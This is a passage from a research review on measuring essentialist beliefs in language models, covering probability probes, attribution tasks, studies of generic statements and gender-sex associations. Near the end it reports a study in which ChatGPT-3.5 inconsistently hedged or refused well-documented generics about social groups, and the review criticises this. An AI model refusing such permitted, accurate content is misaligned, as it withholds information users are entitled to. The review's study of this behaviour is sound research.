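| Bad luck | External | Can change | .10 | .10 |

Both models have d = .80 − .20 = .60. But model A's explanations for the student's failure mostly cite a lack of effort, which she could correct before the next exam, while model B's mostly cite a lack of ability, which implies that she will fail again.

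The two middle columns come from the psychologist Bernard Weiner. Locus is whether a cause lies inside the person, and stability is whether it lasts. A score for stability, built in the same way as d, separates the two models:

s = (p_ability + p_difficulty) − (p_effort + p_luck)

Model A scores −.40 and model B scores +.40.

An explanation can also be stable without being essentialist, since a hard course can stay hard without implying anything about the student. Even d and s together can mislead. A model that gives each explanation .25 has d = 0 and s = 0, and so does a model that gives ability .50 and luck .50, although the second puts twice as much weight on a lasting inner trait. The most useful number for testing essentialism is p_ability itself, which is .20 for model A and .60 for model B.

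That number still depends on how people and models understand "ability". An incremental theorist, in Dweck and colleagues' terms, might take "low ability" to mean that the student hasn't learned to program yet. Effort is also ambiguous, because a lack of it can be temporary ("she didn't study") or a lasting trait ("she is lazy"). A researcher could remove the ambiguity by including the duration in the options, for example "She has not learned the basics yet" and "She has never had the mind for programming."

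Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only locus, not stability or Weiner's third dimension, controllability (whether the cause was within someone's control). They also note that four fixed options exclude many ordinary explanations, such as that someone won no prize because she never entered the competition.

### Probability probes

In a probability probe, the researcher gives the model an unfinished sentence instead of a question and calculates the probability the model assigns to different endings. In *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025) gave 16 open models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B, openings such as "The person who has testosterone is" and calculated the probability of "a man", "a woman", "nonbinary" and several other endings. When a model split an ending into several pieces, the researchers added the logarithms of the pieces' probabilities.

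"A man" is a much commoner phrase than "nonbinary" in almost any context, so it is risky to compare the two after the same opening. Hafner and colleagues therefore also compare one ending after two matched openings:

log P("a man" | testosterone) − log P("a man" | estrogen)

"A man" is a common phrase, which raises both terms, so the effect largely cancels out. As a further check, the paper also calculates the probability of 47 irrelevant nouns, such as "windscreen". If a model assigns a higher probability to "windscreen" than to "genderqueer" as a description of a person, it may not have learned what "genderqueer" means, and the word's low probability is poor evidence of a view about gender.

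Length causes a similar problem, because every extra word lowers the probability of a sentence. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) adjusts each reply's log probability for its length, so that a model does not seem to prefer a reply just because it is short.

The probe in *Gender Trouble in Language Models* tests whether a model links gender to biology. It does not separate belief in an essence from knowledge of frequencies, since anyone who knows who usually has a prostate would expect "The person who has a prostate is" to end with "a man". Testing whether a model treats a trait as inborn requires sentences that include the explanation. A researcher could compare "Boys fight because they are born that way" with "Boys fight because they are taught that way", and repeat the comparison with girls.

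Hafner and colleagues argue that even small differences in probability are meaningful, because a model always gives the same probabilities for the same sentence. This seems too generous, since a rewording such as "Someone with testosterone is" might produce different probabilities, and a small difference could easily reverse.

### What models write freely

Most people who use a model ask it to write something, so researchers also look for signs of essentialism in ordinary text. One sign is that descriptions of a group's members are all alike. Lee and Lai (2024), in *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in GPT-4*, asked an early 2024 version of GPT-4 to complete sentences about people with different names, such as what sport someone was playing. They then calculated the chance that two randomly chosen completions would differ:

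P_d = 1 − Σ p_i²

Here p_i is the share of completions that give answer i. If ten completions for one name give five sports twice each, P_d is 1 − 5 × .04 = .80. If ten completions for another name give basketball six times, tennis twice and swimming twice, P_d is .56.

Researchers had previously measured likeness by using a separate model, called an encoder, to convert whole texts into lists of numbers, and then comparing the lists. Lee and Lai point out that the encoder may have its own biases and treat texts about a minority as more alike than they are. Single-word answers avoid this problem but contain much less information. The measure captures the likeness component only superficially at best, because a model could give every man in a group the same sport without treating the men as alike underneath.

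Abstract wording is another sign of essentialist reasoning. "Leo pushed his brother" describes an event, while "Leo is a bully" describes Leo's character. A researcher could ask a model to summarize the same incident many times with different names, remove the names from the summaries, and have readers rate how much each one describes the person rather than the act. This is an indirect test of immutability, since calling someone a bully implies that he will act that way again.

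Researchers can also count generics, such as "boys like trucks", as a share of everything a model writes about a group. Rose and colleagues describe the standard view that people pass on beliefs about essences mainly through generics. But some generics, such as "librarians work in libraries", imply nothing about a group's nature, so the count should include only those that attribute a trait to the group. It should also note whether the model then explains the trait by birth or by upbringing.

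The free text a model writes depends heavily on the prompt. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) tested 56 models by having them complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". Models with only pretraining could do this, but many chat models could not, because their developers had tuned them for conversation. The researchers therefore added sentences from ordinary web pages to the prompt, which meant the model was also responding to that text.

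### What can go wrong

Developers train chat models to avoid prejudiced statements, so a direct question about a group may measure little besides that training. *Mind vs. Mouth* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was inconsistent between two stages of a test on gender and occupations, and attributes this to a gap between unconscious and conscious bias. A simpler explanation is that training had changed some kinds of answer more than others. Hafner and colleagues cite work by Hofmann and colleagues in which efforts to remove bias reduced openly racist stereotypes but worsened prejudice against a dialect. Researchers should therefore also test models indirectly, using pairs of stories that differ only in a name or a way of speaking. They should report refusals separately, because if a model refuses to answer about race but not about occupation, leaving the refusals out will distort any comparison between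 the two.

Wording is a problem for every method. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) found that GPT-3 often did as well as people or better on stories from published experiments, but that small changes to the stories could make its answers much worse. Lee and Lai found that minor changes to a prompt altered which groups GPT-4 described as more alike. In *A Review of Incorporating Psychological Theories in LLMs*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) cite a study in which GPT-4o's scores on a personality questionnaire changed when the researchers switched languages.

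Raj and colleagues checked their test by replacing phrases like "X, a German" with "X, who is German". Llama-3.3-70B chose the same explanation in most cases, and they concluded that the wording made little difference. But averaged over the ten settings, the answer changed about 6 per cent of the time for British people and about 15 per cent for Africans. An apparent difference between those groups could therefore partly reflect unstable answers. Researchers should write several versions of every item and report how much the results vary across them for each group.

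The answer format can also create a false difference between models and people. A model that answers "yes" to "Is honesty inborn?" might choose 4 out of 7 if given a scale. *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (2023) compared GPT-4's yes-or-no answers with people's ratings on a scale, and GPT-4 looked more black-and-white than the people. The researchers then repeated the test, giving GPT-4 the same scale.

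Some classic experiments are probably in the training text, along with their results. A model that says a raccoon painted like a skunk is still a raccoon may only be repeating a textbook. Unfamiliar stories reduce this risk, and Zhang and colleagues wrote new items for this kind of test. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) shows how to produce them in bulk. The team wrote paired templates that differ in one feature and had GPT-4o fill in the details, which produced 30,000 tests of biases in management decisions. They checked 300 by hand and found three with flaws that could affect the result. Some of the new stories should have the opposite answer to the famous one, so a model that repeats the famous answer will get them wrong.

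A model may also describe what people believe without endorsing it. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, argues that someone who types "Mao Zedong was" into a model is asking which words are likely to come next, not what the model thinks, and that the answer depends on whose writing the developers used. A test of essentialism therefore has to distinguish a model that calls criminals born bad in its own advice from one that does so only when summarizing Victorian opinion.

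A model's default answers can reflect a particular point of view. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026), models rated Straattaal, a street language, against another variety of Dutch. The gap in social class ratings moved by about 12 units when the models were told to answer as members of the group that uses Straattaal, but hardly moved when they were told to answer as outsiders, so with no instruction they had already been answering much as outsiders would. A test of essentialism should include separate questions about what most people would say and what the evidence supports, and then require a decision, such as whether to admit a student. If the essentialist answers appear only when the question is about what most people would say, the model is describing public opinion.

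Finally, some traits are stable, and often nobody knows how stable. Raj and colleagues accept that there is no correct explanation of why an imaginary person failed, and that they can only look for differences between groups. Researchers can learn a little more by including traits whose stability is known. Red-green colour blindness, for example, is usually inborn and lasting, while a person's first language is learned. If a model's answers describe both as changeable, they avoid essentialism only by being wrong about colour blindness. For traits in between, such as aggression, researchers can measure how evidence of change affects a model's answers.

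### A stronger test

A better test would vary the group, the evidence of change and the form of the question within the same stories. Suppose a fourteen-year-old boy has bullied classmates for a year. In one version, the story ends there. In another, the school's records show six months without an incident, and in a third, the good behaviour followed a move to a new school. The boy's name or background also changes between versions. The model might rate the chance that he will be a bully at eighteen, choose an explanation for his behaviour, write a short report for his next school, or decide whether to review his case in a year.

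The main result would be how far the model changes its forecast when given evidence of improvement. For example, without such evidence, a hypothetical model might put the chance of bullying again at 70 per cent for each of two boys from different groups. When told that both have behaved well for six months, it might lower the chance to 40 per cent for the first boy but only to 60 per cent for the second. A test without the evidence would have found no difference between them. The model has treated the second boy's character as harder to change, and because the boys' records are the same, we can see this without knowing how stable bullying really is.

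Plain subtraction is the best way to score the difference between paired answers. Malberg and colleagues instead divide the difference by the larger answer, so in the simplest case a move between 1 and 2 on a seven-point scale counts as .50, but a move between 6 and 7 counts as .14. That would exaggerate changes for groups that start with low forecasts.

The groups should include some that people see as natural, such as women, and some they see as entitative, such as members of a political party. With four groups, three kinds of evidence and four forms of question, each story has 48 versions. Fifty stories, each in five wordings, would make 12,000 prompts, less than a tenth as many as *Talent or Luck?* used.

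People should answer the same items as the model, with the same wording and scales. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether the model is more essentialist than the people it might advise. The size of the effect matters as well as its direction. *Davinci the Dualist* (2023) describes a test of an intuition other than essentialism, that thoughts are less likely than other traits to show up in the brain. GPT-3's answers correlated with those of 20 people who read the same wording, but the effect was about six times as large in the people, so the correlation alone would have made the two seem much more alike than they were.

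Researchers also have to choose carefully whose judgements they compare a model's answers with. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 models with human judgements of responsibility and blame. Its stories are a good example of how to vary one feature of a case while randomizing names and details. But the human judgements came from two psychology experts, and the researchers kept only the questions on which both agreed. This makes sense for a test of accuracy, but in a test of essentialism it would remove the ambiguous cases, where a belief in fixed natures is most likely to affect the answer. A larger sample of ordinary adults, from more than one country, would show how much people disagree.

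The answer options also need checking. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* provides a good example, although it concerns beliefs about oneself, such as being worthless or unlovable. Nine clinically trained raters sorted 576 replies by the belief they expressed, without seeing the intended answers. They got 79.5 per cent right, compared with 16.7 per cent expected from guessing. The researchers also gave a shorter version to 515 adults, and those who chose more negative replies tended to have lower self-esteem and be lonelier. For essentialism, raters would sort explanations by whether they treat a trait as inborn, lasting but not inborn, or changeable.

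With open models, researchers can examine the internal numbers as well as the answers. Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from those numbers whether, for example, a person in a story could have prevented the harm, and tested it on types of story it had not seen. They then shifted the numbers in the direction the classifier had found and measured whether the model assigned more blame, using random shifts for comparison. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) used a related method on motives and found that a model can give the same verdicts as people while differing from them in what it spontaneously attributes to the person. It also warns that such a classifier may not capture everything the model represents about motive. In the bullying test, a classifier trained to detect improvement could help explain why a forecast doesn't change.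 If it detects the six good months, the model has probably represented them but given them little weight. If it doesn't, the model may never have represented them, which would be a reading failure rather than evidence of essentialism.

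## Can a model pick up essentialist thinking from text alone?

If a language model treats people as having fixed natures, it must have learned to do so from its training data, which is mostly text. Psychologists think that generics, which are sentences such as "boys like trucks", do much to spread this belief among people. Parents often use generics with young children, and say "most boys" or "many boys" far less often. Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie (2025), in *How generic language shapes the development of social thought*, argue that children learn from these sentences both what boys like and that boys are a separate kind of person.

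### What generics do to people

The clearest evidence comes from experiments on an invented group, since nobody has prior opinions about it. Leshin, Leslie and Rhodes showed 204 children a sixteen-page picture book about people called Zarpies, in which each page showed a different Zarpie doing something unusual. Some children heard generic sentences, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", while others heard "This Zarpie is scared of ladybugs" with the same picture. The children who heard generic sentences gave more essentialist answers about Zarpies afterwards. Rhodes and colleagues report that across experiments of this type, generic sentences make both children and adults more likely to think that Zarpies are born with their habits, that many Zarpies share them, and that an individual Zarpie couldn't be different, even though the sentences don't mention birth or whether a Zarpie can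 change. The effect lasts for at least several days.

With children, the content of the generic matters surprisingly little. In one experiment, some children heard that Zarpies have striped hair because someone teaches them to paint it. Although this explanation denies that the stripes are inborn, these children saw Zarpies in more essentialist terms than children who heard the same explanation about a single Zarpie. In another experiment, children who heard two speakers disagree about whether Zarpies have striped hair learned nothing reliable about anyone's hair, but they still became more essentialist than children who heard one speaker correct "Zarpies" to "this Zarpie". *Speaking of Kinds* (2022) also found that corrections of this sort limit what children infer from a category.

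Something similar seems to happen at home. Parents who use proportionally more generics about gender have children with more essentialist views of gender, even when researchers count only generics that contradict a stereotype, such as "Girls play football". This is only a correlation, and these parents may differ from others in many ways. But one step in this process has experimental support, since parents whom researchers led to see a group in essentialist terms then used more generics about it with their children. If writers do the same, ordinary text contains evidence of which groups people essentialize, and a language model could pick it up.

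In Rhodes and colleagues' account, children already expect some social categories to mark deep differences between people, and generics help them find out which ones. Children also consider what the speaker knows and could have said instead. When they heard that Zarpies are good at painting, they concluded that another invented group, the Gorps, were not, but only if they thought the speaker knew about both groups. A language model would also have to learn this expectation and this way of reasoning about speakers from text, or do without them.

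Some psychologists doubt that generics convey essences. Noyes and Keil (2020) tested 240 American children and reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*. On their view, a child can learn that Zarpies are a real kind of people without supposing that an inner essence makes them so. Adults also seem to pay more attention than children to the content of generics. They take a group's features to be innate after hearing biological generics about it, but not social ones. Rhodes and colleagues reply that the effect of generics shouldn't be judged from one component of essentialism, but they accept that generics may promote the idea of a natural kind more consistently than the idea of a hidden cause.

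Shapira, Wolcott and colleagues (2025), in *How and when do generic language and structural explanations shape essentialist beliefs*, measured ten components of essentialism and found that generics about invented groups raised it broadly. In a second experiment, they added a structural explanation to some generics, tracing the trait to the group's circumstances. This reduced essentialist readings for invented groups but slightly increased them for real ones, such as Mexican immigrants. Perhaps readers who already have a picture of a real group interpret the explanation to fit it. Results about invented groups may not carry over to groups that people have heard about all their lives. They also may not carry over to real groups when the reader is a model, since models have processed an enormous number of sentences about groups such as immigrants.

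### An early direct test

Zhang and colleagues reasoned that if language transmits essentialist beliefs, a system trained only on language should show them. They first tested GPT-3 and BLOOM on stories from sixteen studies in seven published papers. The table shows how often each model's answers matched those of most people.

| Task | Year of paper | Story states purpose | GPT-3 agreement | BLOOM agreement |
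|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | 1989 | Yes | 72% | 2% |
| Transformation | 1991 | No | 37% | 75% |
| Switched at birth | 1991 | No | 19% | 40% |
| Transformation | 1992 | No | 49% | 42% |
| Transformation | 2007 | No | 91% | 68% |
| Switched at birth | 2007 | No | 7% | 27% |
| Transformation | 2019 | Yes | 75% | 48% |
| Switched at birth | 2019 | Yes | 69% | 48% |
| Transformation | 2020 | Yes | 63% | 59% |
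| Switched at birth | 2020 | Yes | 70% | 65% |

GPT-3 mostly agreed with people when the story stated what a thing was for. It did badly on the switched-at-birth studies that left this out, including the 1991 studies Gelman co-wrote. Answers too vague to classify counted as disagreement, so where agreement was 7 per cent, the other 93 per cent can include vague answers as well as ones favouring upbringing. Even so, GPT-3 showed little sign of the belief that an animal's nature comes from its birth parents, which is among the most familiar parts of essentialism.

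The team then wrote new transformation stories about twelve things. Four were living kinds, such as chickens and worms, four were non-living natural kinds, such as lightning and soil, and four were artefacts, such as beds and microwaves. They asked GPT-3 ten times what each thing was for and used its most common answer, which for chickens was to produce eggs.

GPT-3 became about 80 percentage points more likely to call something a new thing when its purpose changed, but only 11 points more likely when its looks changed. For BLOOM, the increases were 15 and 6 points, though the researchers advise caution because so many of its answers were unclear. In a second experiment, they described a thing's material instead of its purpose. Changing the material moved GPT-3's answers by 46 points, and changing the looks moved them by 26. The third experiment varied purpose, material and looks together.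 Purpose had a larger effect than material, by 74 points for artefacts and 59 for living things, but by only 7 for non-living natural kinds.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that language alone may be enough to produce essentialist beliefs, and that purpose matters most. Their experiments support the narrower claim that a model trained on text can give more weight to what a thing does than to what it looks like. GPT-3 relied on purpose most when judging artefacts, which most psychologists think people don't essentialize at all. Someone can think that a microwave that no longer heats food is hardly a microwave without believing that microwaves have a hidden nature. David Rose, a member of the team, has argued elsewhere that people treat purposes as essences. GPT-3's answers can be called essentialist under that theory, but they don't show that the theory is right.

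The wording of the stories also favoured purpose. Each story described the thing's looks once but its purpose twice, first by what it no longer did and then by what it did instead. It also presented the purpose as something scientists had found by running tests, which makes it seem the more trustworthy fact. The purposes came from GPT-3's own answers, so they were phrases it already associated with the things. The researchers have a partial reply, which is that the stories described looks by naming the thing ("looked like a chicken"). This should have pulled the model towards answering "chicken", but it usually answered according to purpose.

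The first step is also hard to compare with the rest, because the team used text-curie-001, a smaller version of GPT-3, for the published studies and text-davinci-002 for the new stories. The larger version might have done better on the switched-at-birth studies, so the results don't show whether any single model relied strongly on purpose but had a weak grasp of birth.

None of the stories were about human groups. For a social version, researchers could ask whether a woman is still a mother if she stops doing what people think mothers are for. We can't predict GPT-3's answer to that question from its answers about chickens and microwaves.

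Even if GPT-3's answers matched people's perfectly, they wouldn't settle the debate about how children become essentialists. GPT-3 learned from the writing of adults who already held essentialist beliefs, and from far more language than any child hears. Its answers can show that text contains enough evidence of those beliefs for a model to reproduce some of them, which makes essentialist output from models a real possibility.

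### Does "bears" mean "all bears"?

GPT-3 and BLOOM are now old, and researchers have since tested newer models on narrower questions about generics, including whether they treat "bears" differently from "all bears". A statement about "bears" allows for exceptions, so a model that ignores the difference will treat the members of a group as more alike than the writer said they were.

Padmanabhan, Song and Misra (2026), in *Bears, all bears, and some bears*, started with ten models that accept both images and text and kept the two that could reliably recognize objects and use "all" and "some" correctly, Qwen3-VL 4B and 8B. They told these models an invented fact, such as that bears have the T9 hormone, so that the models couldn't have memorized the answer, and asked whether a particular bear had it. Both models gave "yes" the highest probability when the fact was about "all bears", a lower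 one for "bears" and the lowest for "some bears". Four-year-olds and adults showed the same order in a 2002 experiment.

The researchers also examined the 8B model's internal numbers. In the middle layers (stages of processing), the numbers for "every bear" were close to those for "all bears", and the numbers for "a bear" were close to those for "bears". The model seemed to group sentences by how far they generalize, not only by their wording. The researchers didn't test whether this grouping affects the model's answers. The models had also trained on images, so they didn't learn from text alone.

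An older group of models did worse on a test of logic. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 28 models from 2023 and 2024 premises such as "dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog". It is reasonable to infer that David has a tail, and the models answered problems of this form correctly about 80 per cent of the time. But the conclusion doesn't follow deductively, because David might be an exception. When asked whether it did, the models wrongly answered "yes" about 75 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as they answered "yes" when the premise was about "all dogs".

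Those averages include some very weak models. The models that did best on the first question tended to do worst on the second, which suggests that some were simply inclined to say yes. But several models treated generics as universal in their written reasoning, for example by taking an exception as proof that a generic was false. Asking models that had scored above 75 per cent to reason step by step lowered their accuracy by about 11 points on average.

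These results don't necessarily conflict with those for Qwen3-VL. A model might assign a 95 per cent probability to a particular bear having the hormone after reading "all bears" and 80 per cent after reading "bears". If it had to answer in one word, it would answer "yes" in both cases, which would hide the difference. In an earlier study by other researchers, many people made a similar mistake by accepting "All ducks lay eggs", although male ducks don't. Kirkpatrick and Sterken scored the models against expert opinion and didn't test people, so we can't tell whether the models did worse than ordinary readers.

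### When does a model accept a generic?

Members of a group can share a trait that isn't part of what the group is. Airplanes have both wings and passengers, but only wings seem to be part of what an airplane is. In *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026) tested whether models can tell these two kinds of trait apart. They first presented the work in 2024.

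Researchers had 84 Americans rate 208 generics (general statements about a kind of thing) from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true). "Airplanes have wings" scored 2.9, and adding "because they are airplanes" lowered it only to 2.6. "Airplanes have passengers" fell from 1.8 to 0.6 with the same addition. The raters thus distinguished a trait tied to being an airplane from one that airplanes just commonly have. Traits tied to a kind are usually also more common, so a model could appear to make this distinction just by tracking how common a trait is. After the researchers adjusted for this statistically, six early models, including BERT and GPT-2, showed almost no sign of the distinction, GPT-3.5 showed a faint one, and GPT-4 showed a clear one.

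Hu and colleagues tested the early and later models differently, which makes the results harder to compare. For the early models, they measured how close the internal representation of "airplanes" was to that of "have wings". They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate the sentences, as people had done. Those two models had also been tuned, so they were not trained only to predict text.

The question in these studies that comes closest to essentialism is whether airplanes have wings "because they are airplanes", since it concerns whether belonging to a kind explains a trait. But a person can accept that explanation without believing in essences, knowing that engineers put the wings there. Some of the sentences were about people, such as that professors are absent-minded, but Hu and colleagues didn't report those results separately.

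Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, tested twelve more recent models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They started from a formula that other researchers had fitted to people's ratings in 2022:

A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

A is how acceptable people find a generic, from −3 to +3. P is prevalence, the chance from 0 to 100 that a member of the kind has the trait. C is cue validity, how strongly the trait suggests something belongs to this kind rather than a similar one, also from −3 to +3.

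When C is 0, raising prevalence from 10 to 90 lifts acceptability from −1.41 to 1.79, so people reject the generic when the trait is rare and accept it when it is common. When C is 2.5, the same change lifts acceptability from 1.24 to 2.44, so people accept the generic even when the trait is rare. This is why "Mosquitoes carry malaria" sounds true even though few mosquitoes carry it.

The same pattern can exaggerate differences between human groups. Rhodes and colleagues give the example of a policy that 25 per cent of Democrats and 5 per cent of Republicans support. People who know these figures accept the statement "Democrats support it", but people who hear only the statement tend to assume that most Democrats do.

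Models combined prevalence and cue validity much as people do, though less clearly. The two factors explained 55 per cent of the variation in people's ratings and between 3 and 42 per cent in the models'. Whether a trait seemed characteristic of the kind also mattered. Most of the larger models rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do, although most Canadians are. The strongest influence was whether a model judged the statement factually accurate, but models still rejected up to a quarter of the statements they had rated accurate.

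Abassy and colleagues also tested whether these factors affect a model's judgement or are only correlated with it. In six smaller models, they shifted the internal numbers in the direction associated with factual accuracy. A standard shift raised acceptability by 0.59 to 2.50 points, while a shift of the same size in a random direction changed it by at most 0.11. The factors therefore seem to influence these models' judgements.

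The models recognized which traits were striking but gave this almost no weight. By contrast, the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie argued in a well-known 2008 account that people accept a generic on very little evidence if the trait is dangerous, although later work found this effect only for traits of moderate prevalence. If the models' pattern held for human groups, a model would go from a few violent acts to "they are violent" less readily than Leslie's account predicts people would. But Abassy and colleagues did not test generics about social groups, and they list this as future work.

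### Chatbots and generics about people

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, compared how 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 interpret research findings. All of them rated how broadly the same 18 findings applied and how credible they were. The findings were worded as generics, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". The researchers had predicted that laypeople would interpret them more broadly than scientists or models would. Laypeople did rate the generics as broader and more credible than most scientists did, but the models rated them higher still.

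A few of the findings were about groups of people, including one that autistic people spend more time on screens each day and are at higher risk of screen addiction. A model that applies this to all autistic people makes them seem more alike than the evidence supports. But the ratings measured how broadly a finding applies and whether to believe it, not whether the trait is inborn or lasting. Someone could believe that every autistic person uses screens heavily and think the reason is that they have nothing else to do.

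Models also produce generics. When Peters and Chin‐Yee had ten models summarize scientific texts in a 2025 study, the models often replaced qualified claims with generics. The study covered almost 5,000 summaries, and in the worst cases up to 73 per cent had inaccurate conclusions, according to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Adults make the same kind of mistake, often remembering a sentence about "most" members of a group as a plain generic. A summary that turns "most of the immigrants in this survey" into "immigrants" uses the form that led people to essentialize Zarpies, even though it adds no claim about anyone's nature.

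Chatbots can also be too reluctant to use generics. Zhu (2026), a philosopher, found that ChatGPT-3.5 inconsistently hedged or refused generics about social groups, even when they described well-documented patterns, such as that women are more likely to be attacked when walking alone at night. Zhu argues that this can hide important truths about how society treats people, and suggests that chatbots should use such generics but clarify how far they apply.

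Research on people makes it hard to be confident in that remedy. American parents who used more generics about race had children with more racial bias, even though most of the generics were about discrimination. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, explaining a trait by circumstances slightly increased essentialist readings for real groups. Clarifying how far a generic applies may work better than explaining its causes, particularly with adults.

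Zhu's case study concerns one old model, and later chatbots may behave differently. Still, the uneven hedging suggests that tuning made ChatGPT-3.5 cautious about certain sentences without teaching it to distinguish consistently between claims about a group's nature and claims about its circumstances. "Women are more likely to be attacked" describes what other people do to women, so avoiding essentialism is little reason for a chatbot to refuse it.

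### Learning the belief or copying the wording

These studies may show that text is enough to produce essentialist judgement, as Zhang and colleagues believe, or only that models copy the way essentialists write without learning how essentialist beliefs fit together. In that second case, a model might continue "Boys fight because" with "they are born that way", yet draw no conclusion about whether a particular boy could stop fighting.

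Models have evidently learned something general about how kinds support inferences, so they can't only be copying. Qwen3-VL extended invented facts to new animals in the same order as people did. The models in Kirkpatrick and Sterken's study gave very similar answers when nonsense words replaced real kinds, with an average correlation of .95 across the main inference patterns. GPT-4 distinguished traits tied to a kind from traits that are merely common, which is hard to do by counting how often words appear together.

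The evidence for the other parts of essentialism is much weaker. The only results here on inborn origin come from GPT-3 and BLOOM, and GPT-3 did worst on the stories where the answer depended on birth. None of the studies tested whether a model treats members of human groups as able to change. Some of the models' reasoning also looks fragile. Kirkpatrick and Sterken found that swapping two premises could change a model's accuracy considerably, though their order makes no logical difference. Still, a model need not show every part of essentialism for its essentialism to be taken seriously, since people often hold some parts without the others.

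So text, with some help from tuning, seems to be enough for a model to treat kinds as a guide to what their members are like. It is still unclear whether this is also enough for a model to treat a group's traits as inborn and unchangeable. The Zarpie experiment would be a good way to find out. Kirkpatrick and Sterken included Zarpies among their nonsense kinds, but only to test inferences such as whether Sue the Zarpie lives in the ocean. A researcher could give a model the picture book's sentences in either generic or specific form, using a new name because "Zarpies" now appears throughout the psychological literature. The model would then answer the questions the children answered, such as whether a baby born to this group but raised elsewhere would share its habits. If the generic version produced more essentialist answers, the model would have drawn the same conclusion as the children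 from sentences that never mention birth.

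## Do models treat social groups as natural, fixed and uniform?

The Zarpie experiment would show what a model infers about an unfamiliar group. Researchers already have some evidence about real groups, which appear often in training text. Most of this evidence is about gender and race. More of it addresses whether models treat a group's members as alike than whether they treat membership as inborn or permanent.

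### Gender and the body

The study by Hafner and colleagues comes closest to testing naturalness. They measured how strongly models link gender to biological sex by pairing openings such as "The person who has testosterone is" with seven endings: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" (a term some Indigenous North Americans use). The openings covered ten sex characteristics in matched pairs, such as testosterone and estrogen, or a prostate and a uterus. They tested 16 models from five families (GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, Llama and Mistral), which ranged from 60 million to 70 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

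Every model always gave "a man" or "a woman" as the most likely ending. The largest Llama and Mistral models ranked "a man" first after all five male characteristics and "a woman" first after all five female ones. The largest models in the other three families did so for most characteristics.

The researchers combined these probabilities into a single score for each model, which rises as the model favours conventional pairings over the other six endings. Every model scored above zero. The smallest T5 model scored 0.42 and Mixtral-8x7B, the larger of the two Mistral models, scored 3.22. Across all 16 models, the rank correlation between size and score was .89, where 1 would mean that every larger model scored higher than every smaller one.

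The small models are mostly older and learned from different text, so size may not be why larger models score higher. But the largest model in each family also outscored the smallest, which makes size a more plausible explanation. A bigger concern is that the score compares different endings after the same opening, so a model could raise its score just by learning that words like "genderqueer" are rare.

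The published formula also gives a nonzero score to a model with no preference. For each characteristic, it adds the log probability of the conventional ending and subtracts those of the other six, so a model that gave every ending a probability of one in a thousand would score about 49 instead of zero. The reported scores are far too small to have come from this formula, so the researchers presumably took averages at some point.

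A fairer comparison keeps the ending the same and changes the opening. Here too, most models gave "a man" a higher probability after the male characteristic and "a woman" a higher probability after the female one, and larger models did so more consistently. Larger models therefore seem to tie gender to sex more closely, but the correlation of .89 may overstate the trend.

### Is the link a harm or a fact about usage?

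Hafner and colleagues treat a strong link between gender and sex as a harm. They follow the philosopher Judith Butler, who argued that language helps create gender categories as well as describe them. On this view, a model that makes other combinations of gender and sex improbable reinforces the "folk understanding" of gender as binary, immutable and physical. For example, defining womanhood by the ability to conceive excludes transgender women and also harms other women who can't or don't want to become pregnant.

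Other researchers have treated the same link as knowledge worth keeping. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the association between "woman" and "homemaker" from an early language system but deliberately kept those between prostate cancer and "he" and between ovarian cancer and "she". A supporter of this choice could argue that most people with a prostate are men, and that a model that predicted otherwise would be worse at both language and medicine.

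This second view seems right about what the probabilities can show. A model that ranks "a man" first after "prostate" has made a good guess about a stranger, and someone who thinks gender is entirely a matter of identity would guess the same. The guess is weaker for testosterone, which women's bodies also produce, but writers who mention a person's testosterone may still be writing about a man more often than not. The folk understanding is essentialist mainly because it includes the belief that the body permanently determines a person's gender, and none of these openings test for that belief. The opening "She was born with a prostate, so she is really" would test for it better.

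This doesn't refute the argument about harm, because applying an accurate average to everyone can still hurt the exceptions, for instance if a clinic's software assumes that no man needs cervical screening. But a model could make that mistake without treating gender as an essence.

The comparison with 47 unrelated nouns, such as "courthouse", counts against the models on either view. T5-3B consistently rated all five of the less common gender terms below the median noun, and Mixtral did the same for "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit". People don't use nouns like "courthouse" to describe a person, so these ratings don't reflect how people use the words. The nouns were 9 to 13 letters long, about the same as the gender terms, so length is unlikely to explain the result. The simplest explanation is that the models had barely learned these gender terms, which is a real failing but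 not evidence that they treat gender as having a fixed nature.

The results on illness are mixed. The researchers measured how probable the models found 40 mental and 70 physical illnesses as endings to phrases such as "The person who is nonbinary has", and compared each probability with the one after "The person who is a man has". Transgender and gender-diverse terms consistently shifted the models towards mental rather than physical illness, while "a woman" did so only in GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The shift for transgender and gender-diverse terms could be because psychiatric manuals long classified gender variance as a disorder, and because much writing about transgender people's health is about mental health.

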